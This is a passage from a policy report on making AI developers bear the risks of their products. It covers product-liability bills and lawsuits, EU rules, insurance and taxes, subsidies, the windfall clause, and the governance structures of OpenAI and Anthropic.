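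The eight suits also bear on competition. Citing whistleblowers, the states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. Iowa adds a separate count about how the company tested autonomous agents. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If the cases go forward, the states can demand internal documents, which might include launch schedules that outsiders have never seen.

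The states have a recent precedent. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), and Meta settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have made the attorneys general more eager to bring similar cases.

### The AI LEAD Act

Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) defines every AI system as a product and would let victims sue in federal court. They could win on any of four grounds: careless design, careless warnings or instructions, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable on the last ground even if it had "exercised all possible care".

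It is uncertain how strict this would be. Under the bill, a claimant alleging careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the bill does not clearly extend this requirement to claims of dangerous defects. If courts extended it anyway, the test would be close to the Center for Humane Technology's, and the triage patient would have to show that a safer assistant was feasible. Otherwise, she might recover damages even from a developer that had already adopted the best design available.

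Other provisions more clearly favour the victim. A jury could infer a defect from the accident alone if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects. A system that broke a safety regulation would automatically count as defective, while compliance would only be evidence that a system was not defective. Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to users under 18, which weakens the argument that a teenager should have known better. Contract terms that waive a victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability would have no effect.

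Deployers would usually escape liability. If the hospital used the assistant as the developer intended and the developer could pay, the court would have to release the hospital on request. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could owe everything the developer would have owed. This would partly solve the problem of judgment-proof developers, since a hospital would have reason to check whether a cheap supplier could pay its debts. But the hospital might also have to pay for a fault it may have had no means of finding. Foreign developers would need to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering a system there.

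The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue. Companies are missing from that list, although the headings of the liability sections mention harm to businesses and the definition of a claimant covers any person. Congress could add companies with one word, but as the list stands, Hugging Face could not be sure of a claim over the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

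The act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. It would also cover lawsuits filed after enactment over harm that occurred before it, which would help existing victims but cannot deter companies' past conduct.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page listed no later action. The bill has gained two more supporters since March 2026, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King, according to PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

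### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a template for state legislatures and has no force until a state adopts it. It covers only frontier models, which it defines as those that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without human control. The draft mentions a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company that controls a frontier model counts as a frontier developer even below that threshold. The law could therefore cover a small developer of a capable model.

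A frontier model would be a product, its output part of that product, and its developer the manufacturer. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could blame someone else's changes to the model only by proving that they were substantial, that it could not have foreseen them, and that they caused the harm. Ordinary retraining would not count, and neither would changes that the developer should have known its release would enable. TheYlast exclusion is aimed at open weights, since a company that publishes them can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards.

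The bill also lets a victim collect the full award from any company whose conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. Suppose the triage patient wins $2 million, the developer is three quarters responsible and the hospital one quarter, and the developer has only $500,000 left. If each paid only its own share, she would receive $1 million. Under joint liability, the hospital would pay the $1.5 million that the developer couldn't cover, and could try to recover part of it from the developer. The hospital might still argue that it owes less, because the bill makes each company liable only "to the extent" that it caused the harm.

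Under the bill, courts would decide whether a model was defective under the state's existing product law, taking into account the developer's testing, security and means of human control. The bill's strictness would thus vary by state, and in states that weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, it would work much like negligence. Its most original provision would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court may infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. Ramakrishnan feared that liability would discourage developers from studying risks, but under this bill a developer with no studies would also be at a legal disadvantage.

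| | Center for Humane Technology (2024) | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those with dangerous abilities or sensitive uses | All AI systems | Frontier models |
| Whom victims can sue | Developer | Developer; deployer if it altered or misused the system, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | Developer, distributor or deployer that caused the harm |
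| New routes for government | Commerce Department and Attorney General | US and state attorneys general | None |
| Effect of meeting safety rules | Court presumes reasonable care | Evidence for the developer | No defence by itself |

The proposals differ most in the fourth row. Both later bills drop the protection that the Center for Humane Technology offered in return for testing and disclosure. Companies are therefore less likely to be rewarded for mere paperwork, but executives can also be less sure that a court will recognise careful work. The Center still supports the AI LEAD Act because it says consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability", though Garcia has given them an unclear one.

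### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product regardless of how it is delivered. It excludes only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. National legislatures write the directive into their own law, so details will vary.

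A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Three rules make this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can get a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

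In a European hospital, the triage patient could therefore begin a claim with the ranking itself and demand the developer's test results. The developer could avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the fault, though countries may limit this defence. This is harder to prove than the developer's own ignorance of the fault. Developers are also liable for faults introduced by their updates, or left in place because they failed to supply security updates.

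The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover companies' losses, discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these harms by making negligence claims easier to prove. Chiefly, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system must therefore rely on national law, along with discrimination and data protection rules.

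Older models stay under the previous directive, but a substantially modified model counts as a new product. Developers replace their models so often that the old rules should soon matter little. No court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot, so it is unclear whether they will produce more compensation than American law does.

### Liability shields and federal preemption

AEI's complaint that special liability for AI favours large companies and Ball's proposal to protect certified developers are part of a wider case against these measures. The main practical argument is that a developer sells one model nationwide and cannot sensibly build a separate version for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the whole country. Critics also argue that juries see the person a model hurt but not the people it helped.

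The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems with clients. In exchange, developers would have to publish their models' specifications and tell the professionals about known weaknesses. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The reasoning is that a doctor is already responsible for mistakes and is well placed to check the system's output.

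In the triage example, that could work if the hospitals had to pay for all their patients' injuries and knew about the fault. The safer design would prevent an average of $120,000 of harm a year at each of the 400 hospitals and cost $50,000 per hospital. Each would therefore gain $70,000 by paying extra for the safer model, and the developer would supply it without any threat of a lawsuit. If only a third of patients received compensation, a hospital would save $40,000 and refuse to pay $50,000. The shield also does nothing for a teenager at home, who has no professional between them and the AI.

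Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, goes further. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) reports that in November the White House drafted an order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. President Trump signed an order to that effect in December. An executive order cannot cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. A challenge to AI statutes would also not affect most of the suits against OpenAI, because they rest on general law about products, negligence and deception.

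Supporters of liability reply that carmakers have long sold one model nationwide under fifty states' injury laws. Where federal law does block such suits, it usually provides some substitute protection. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court barred many claims over medical devices, but only for devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review before sale. AI models face no comparable federal approval, so preemption alone would remove the lawsuit without replacing it. This seems to be the strongest argument against a broad shield, though it would be much weaker if Congress created a demanding review.

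The critics have a better case against the promise of "more predictable legal outcomes" in the AI LEAD Act's findings, because the bill would add a federal claim while letting every state go further. Its sponsors say it would hold companies accountable while allowing them to keep innovating, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A uniform federal standard that replaced state rules would do more to help companies keep innovating, but it would also prevent states from choosing stronger protections.

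### Whether lawsuits have changed the products

Chatbot companies changed their products for young users after the suits began. Character.AI announced new protections for minors within about a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024. Over the next year it added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them in late September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

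The lawsuits may have prompted Character.AI's changes, but the timing also fits other explanations. Designing and testing a safety feature takes more than a day, so the company must have begun its first changes before Garcia sued, though it may have expected her to. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Hawley and other senators proposed banning minors from such chatbots the day before Character.AI announced that it would bar them. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its decision.

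Meta made similar changes without facing a case like Raine. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta restricted what its bots would discuss with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Publicity and political pressure can evidently produce such changes. But Meta was fighting thousands of claims over social media at the time, so its response is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it did not fear lawsuits.

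The causes of these changes are also hard to separate, because the complaints put private chat logs in front of reporters and the parents who sued became witnesses in Congress. When the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed the ban on companion chatbots for minors in April 2026, Hawley thanked the "brave parents" (Whitford, 2026, *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*). The lawsuits probably sped up the changes, at least as much through publicity as through the damages the companies expected to pay.

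It is less clear whether the changes work. Parental controls don't protect a teenager whose parents never set them up, and the October 2026 complaints allege that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around. Suits over earlier conversations can't show whether the new features work, because the deaths happened before the features were introduced. A fair test would compare serious incidents per million teenage users before and after each change, but only the companies have those numbers.

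All of these changes concern who may use a chatbot and how it treats them. They cost little compared with a delayed launch, and they apply mostly to a group that brings in little revenue. No lawsuit has been similarly linked to a longer testing period for a leading model. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved two weeks before the eight states sued, but the reason OpenAI gave was the model's behaviour.

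## Insurance, taxes and subsidies

A developer that loses a lawsuit may pay damages years after it released the model. An insurer has to charge for that possibility in advance, so the risk becomes a cost in the developer's current budget. A tax on risk would have much the same effect, while a subsidy makes precautions cheaper.

### How a premium can reward safety

In the background example, an untested model had an 8% chance of causing a $2 billion accident, and three months of tests cut the chance to 1% but cost the developer $100 million in lost business. If the developer had to pay for all of the harm and bought full insurance, the insurer would charge $160 million for the untested model and $20 million for the tested one, before adding its own costs and profit. Testing would lower the premium by $140 million, which is more than the $100 million in lost business, so the developer would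 test.

If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer ran the tests, it has to charge the same price either way. The developer then saves nothing by testing, so it releases the model without testing, although it would have tested if uninsured. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay part of the loss. If the developer had to pay the first $500 million itself, testing would save it $35 million on average, and a $65 million discount for testing would make up the rest of the $100 million.

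A liability premium also reflects only what the law would make the developer pay, so insurance doesn't correct gaps in liability law. If victims recovered a quarter of their losses, the two premiums would fall to $40 million and $5 million, and the developer would skip the tests. Insurance adds most to the incentives of judgment-proof companies, but they have little reason to buy it unless a law or a customer requires it.

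The insurer also needs an estimate of the risk, but past claims are a poor guide to agents that change every few months. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose using technical tests instead, with realistic trials to show how often an agent fails and red-teaming to show how badly. Their formula multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost and by how much the customer uses the agent, then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the sector and the danger of many claims at once.

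Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and one in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 claim. The expected loss is $500,000. If the insurer adds 50% to cover the risk of simultaneous claims and keeps a quarter of the premium as its margin, it charges $1 million. Safeguards that halve the failure rate would cut the customer's premium by $500,000 a year. This approach seems workable for frequent, modest failures, which tests can count, but much less convincing for a catastrophe that no test has produced.

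### What insurers cover now

Most insured AI risk is covered by policies that do not mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that such policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer that does not know it is covering a risk cannot reward anyone for reducing it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI harms. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard forms for American business liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes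 the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create "content or responses". The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies covering directors and professional errors. S&P Global reports that Berkley, AIG and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

Nobody yet knows how many policies will contain these exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, and noted "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh is not neutral on this question because its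 clients want cover.

Insurers mainly fear that one error will produce thousands of claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire defective production run. Shared models increase this risk, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude failures that originate in shared models for now, though proving which company caused a failure requires detailed logs.

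Specialist cover is growing to fill this gap. Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). A start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor clients' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). In August the coding platform Lovable obtained a certificate that comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market (Stan, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, 2026). Some certification standards require new technical tests every quarter, which gives companies a reason to keep their safeguards current. These products are mostly for businesses that use models or build on them, so they have little direct influence on when a leading developer releases a model.

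The leading developers have little insurance of their own. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even $300 million is about 3% of what OpenAI now takes in each quarter. Both OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle large claims, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, according to Econofact.

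### Compulsory insurance and an industry mutual

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the details of an insurance requirement matter more than its existence. If a law made thousands of AI companies carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risk mostly by waiting for claims. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies they own, which would have no reason to question the developers' release schedules.

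Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least $2 billion of insurance, covering only named catastrophes. The law would ban captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, and would ban policies from excluding the most important dangers, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the ordinary market could not supply much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to jointly cover them.

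A mutual could borrow engineers from its members. It would also keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for, whereas an ordinary insurer's rivals can copy its methods and undercut its prices. Each member would have a financial stake in the others' conduct, but the members would be judging their own industry. Trout concedes that under a negligence rule a single insurer may prefer low industry standards, because courts measure carelessness against common practice; strict liability would remove that incentive.

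The price of insurance alone would probably not slow a release. At a premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover costs $120 million to $200 million a year. If good tests halved the premium, the developer would save at most $100 million a year, while waiting a month cost it $600 million in the earlier example of computing costs. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more. A developer that may not operate without cover has to meet the insurer's conditions, so compulsory insurance works much like a licence issued by a private body.

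The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can compare AI companies' risks, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, replies that insurers can still demand particular safeguards, and that even crude prices based on a company's size discourage it from deploying too widely. Trout also cites 2017, when cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums despite two major attacks. This is evidence that they charged enough to survive, but it doesn't show that they made their customers safer. Trout finds that insurers cope reasonably well with dangers they have recognised but fail badly with those they have not imagined.

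### The nuclear precedent

The United States has capped liability for nuclear power accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The scheme now combines the cap with compulsory insurance and an industry pool. Plant owners must accept liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defences. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

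| Layer | Who pays | Amount for an accident at one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurance | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 covered reactors, in equal shares after the accident | About $15.0 billion, or $158 million each |
| Surcharge | The same 95 reactors | About $0.8 billion |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

After a $3 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $26 million per reactor. No accident has required the owners' share. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost at once. A lawsuit would have taken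 far longer.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the owners do not pay to insure the harm above it. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average harm is $1 million a year, of which the industry would cover $163,000. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $837,000, which is more than half of the average site's yearly premium of about $1.5 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused over $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that without the act, victims might receive less money, and receive it later, because an ordinary power company could go bankrupt. Both sides can be right, since the act improves compensation up to the cap but weakens the owners' incentive to prevent harm above it.

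The scheme's prices do little to encourage care. An operator whose reactor causes an accident pays about 1% of the second layer, the same share as for any other reactor. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to 40% based on engineers' reports, but on a $1.5 million premium that is only $600,000. Inspections, federal licences and the fear of losing the plant probably matter more. However, because owners share the second layer, each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

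An AI version would have far fewer members. With five developers, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. The richest could afford that today, but they would have to pay just after a disaster that might have ruined the industry's sales and share prices. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Larger losses would fall to a mutual insurer, investors in catastrophe bonds and finally the government. A free government guarantee would repeat the subsidy given to nuclear power, so Trout proposes that the government charge for it according to risk.

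### A tax on risk

Such a charge is in effect a tax on an externality, and the government could collect it even for disasters that no fund could compensate. If a model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of uninsured harm, its developer would owe $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $500 million a year. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the tax would not depend on a smaller accident happening first.

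But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the correct bill could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards. That figure is an opinion about AI as a whole, whereas a tax office would need estimates for one developer's model before and after a particular safeguard.

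A government could tax something easier to measure, but then developers would have a reason to reduce that quantity instead of the danger.

| What the tax is levied on | How a developer can lower its bill | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Train smaller or more efficient models | Safety tests use computing too, and a small model can be dangerous |
| Revenue or tokens sold | Sell less | Careful and careless developers pay the same rate |
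| Results of outside safety tests | Fix the faults that the tests find | Developers may train models to pass, and untested dangers go free |

Oil companies pay a fixed tax per barrel into a federal fund for spills. Trout expects this kind of tax not to make companies more careful, because a company with sound tankers pays the same rate as one with leaky tankers. A tax on computing or sales could still reduce the total amount of risky activity. Of the three tax bases in the table, test results come closest to rewarding safety itself, provided that outsiders keep the tests secret and replace them often.

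### Subsidies for safety work

The argument for a subsidy is that safety research also benefits competitors who did not pay for it, so each company does too little of it. A government could give tax credits for such research, pay for outside tests or provide free computing to people who study models' faults. In the background example, a developer expected to pay for a quarter of the harm, so testing saved it $35 million, but the delay lost it $100 million. A $65 million subsidy would be just enough to persuade it to test, and the tests would prevent $140 million of harm.

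However, the $100 million was lost business, and a tax credit normally covers salaries and computing. Even if the tests were free, the developer would still have its main reason to skip them. The government would also pay for work that companies would do anyway. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so developers could claim a safety credit for much of their product development.

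In a race between developers, a safety subsidy can increase the danger. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on capability and $100 million on safety, and the government starts paying half of the safety bill. If the developer does the same safety work and spends the $50 million it saves on capability, it will have a more powerful model with no added protection.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their computing between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. When the developers are alike, making computing more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with computing than safety does. If safety grows faster, a higher price makes a disaster more likely, so either a tax on chips or a subsidy could backfire.

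Subsidising one developer's computing has equally mixed results in the model. It usually helps if that developer is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often increases the danger if the developer is only somewhat more concerned. This is probably because a modest subsidy makes the race closer, and the rivals respond by cutting their own precautions. A large enough subsidy can make the risk as low as desired, but the government would then be paying to put one company far ahead of the rest. These results come from computed examples, so they are more useful for showing that a subsidy can fail than for predicting whether a particular one would. Paying independent researchers whose findings every developer can use seems safer, because it gives no company a lead.

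### The windfall clause

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the general good. The threshold is a share of the world's economic output, so a company with ordinary profits would owe nothing. Suppose the clause takes half of a company's yearly profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company that earned $3 trillion would give away $900 billion and keep $2.1 trillion.

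The proposal's main purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, but a smaller prize should also weaken the race. In Gan's main example, the prize for winning made up half of each company's expected value. If a clause took half of the prize from whichever company won, that share would fall to a third. The reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay would drop from 8.25% to 5.75%, which is still 23 times the reduction needed under a common rule. The clause also wouldn't address motives other than money, such as political power or the belief that one's own company is the safest winner.

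The promise has a low expected cost today because most companies will never earn that much. This makes it easier to persuade them to sign, but a company that considers the windfall very unlikely also has little reason to change its behaviour. If only some developers signed, the others would still be competing for the full windfall.

The greatest doubt is about enforcement. A company could spend its surplus on new data centres to avoid reporting a profit, or move the profitable business to a subsidiary that had not signed. A binding contract could cover some of these tricks, but it would need a counterparty that had the right to sue and was unwilling to renegotiate. By the time the payment fell due, the company might be richer than most governments and have better AI lawyers than anyone else. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows that a developer can revise a voluntary commitment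 when keeping it would hurt its business. A tax on extreme profits would at least bind companies that refused to sign, but governments would have to agree on it before a company with such profits could move them to a country without the tax.

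## Corporate structures meant to limit the profit motive

Taxes, insurance premiums and a windfall clause change how much money a developer's managers can gain or lose. A company's founders can instead change who makes the decisions, by giving control of the board to people who are supposed to put the public before profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. OpenAI's board once used its power to dismiss the chief executive, who returned within days.

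### What directors owe shareholders

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty (not to put their own interests first) and a duty of care (to inform themselves properly before deciding). This duty of care protects the company, unlike the one in accident law, which protects outsiders. Shareholders can vote directors out or sue them for breaching these duties. But in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Ordinary directors could therefore delay a release for three months of tests if they thought an accident would cost the company more than the delay.

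Directors face more legal pressure to put profit first when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

The directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the background example, a director who considered only shareholders' money would skip the tests, which cost the company $100 million and save it $35 million. But the tests also prevent an average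 of $105 million of harm to outsiders, so a director who valued each dollar of that harm at 62 cents or more would run them. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board could also choose a value too low to justify the tests, such as five cents.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. The $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. A person injured by a model can't sue on these grounds without owning enough shares. A wealthy campaigner could now buy enough to qualify but would probably lose, because the business judgment rule protects these decisions too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, reports very little public litigation of this kind. It also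 notes that some scholars consider the legal form almost redundant, since the same rule already lets directors of ordinary companies consider outsiders' interests.

Few public benefit corporations have listed shares, and those that do are far smaller than the AI developers. They include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Their experience is a poor guide to how an AI developer would make a decision that could cost shareholders billions of dollars. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

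### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. When research became too expensive for donors, OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity, with the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole group. Investors agreed to profit caps of up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI's website advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

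A cap on returns can discourage investors from gambling on an extreme outcome. Suppose a reckless strategy has a 2% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, while a careful one reliably returns five times the investment. The reckless strategy returns 20 times the investment on average, so the investor prefers it. Capping returns at 100 times the investment lowers that average to two, and the investor then prefers the careful strategy.

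However, the cap was too high to affect ordinary decisions. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so its profits could have reached $1.3 trillion before the cap applied, which is more than OpenAI was worth in its latest funding round. A month's delay that cost a few hundred million dollars would have hurt investors just as much with the cap as without it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

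The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors demanded his return. On 21 November OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but the employees could make that right useless by leaving. Many employees held equity, which would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. They may also have admired Altman or disliked the board's brief explanation, so their revolt does not prove that they put money before safety.

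The episode is also weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had published a test result showing that a model was dangerous.

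### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director of the business. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI also confirmed that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

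Unlike most public benefit corporations, OpenAI therefore has outside enforcers who hold no shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, and they used that position to bargain over the restructuring. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the result was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

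Aprill's doubt is about the Foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the board of the business, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation itself owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $325 billion at a company valuation of $1.25 trillion. That money is for charitable work, but a director can sincerely believe that a richer foundation does more good and so favour an early release. OpenAI has kept two people somewhat apart from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

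Musk, an early donor who now controls a rival developer, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission by commercialising OpenAI's technology with Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Donors are unreliable enforcers of a charity's purpose. Delaware law does not let them sue over that purpose as such, and a donor who owns a competitor may have other reasons to slow OpenAI down.

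### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation with outside investors since its early days, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than benefit-corporation status because that status permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to serve it. The trust is meant to provide both the accountability and the incentive.

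According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust is an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds one Class T share, which earns nothing and exists to elect directors. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

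凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) names the other four trustees as Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reports that the company announced Stubbs's appointment only days before it filed for its share sale. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support that view, though people with central banking or national security experience may be better than AI researchers at saying no to a powerful executive.

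Anthropic's board has seven seats, and three separate arrangements decide who fills them:

- The trust alone elects three directors.
- Shareholders generally elect another three. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of this vote, so the founders can fill all three seats if they agree.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

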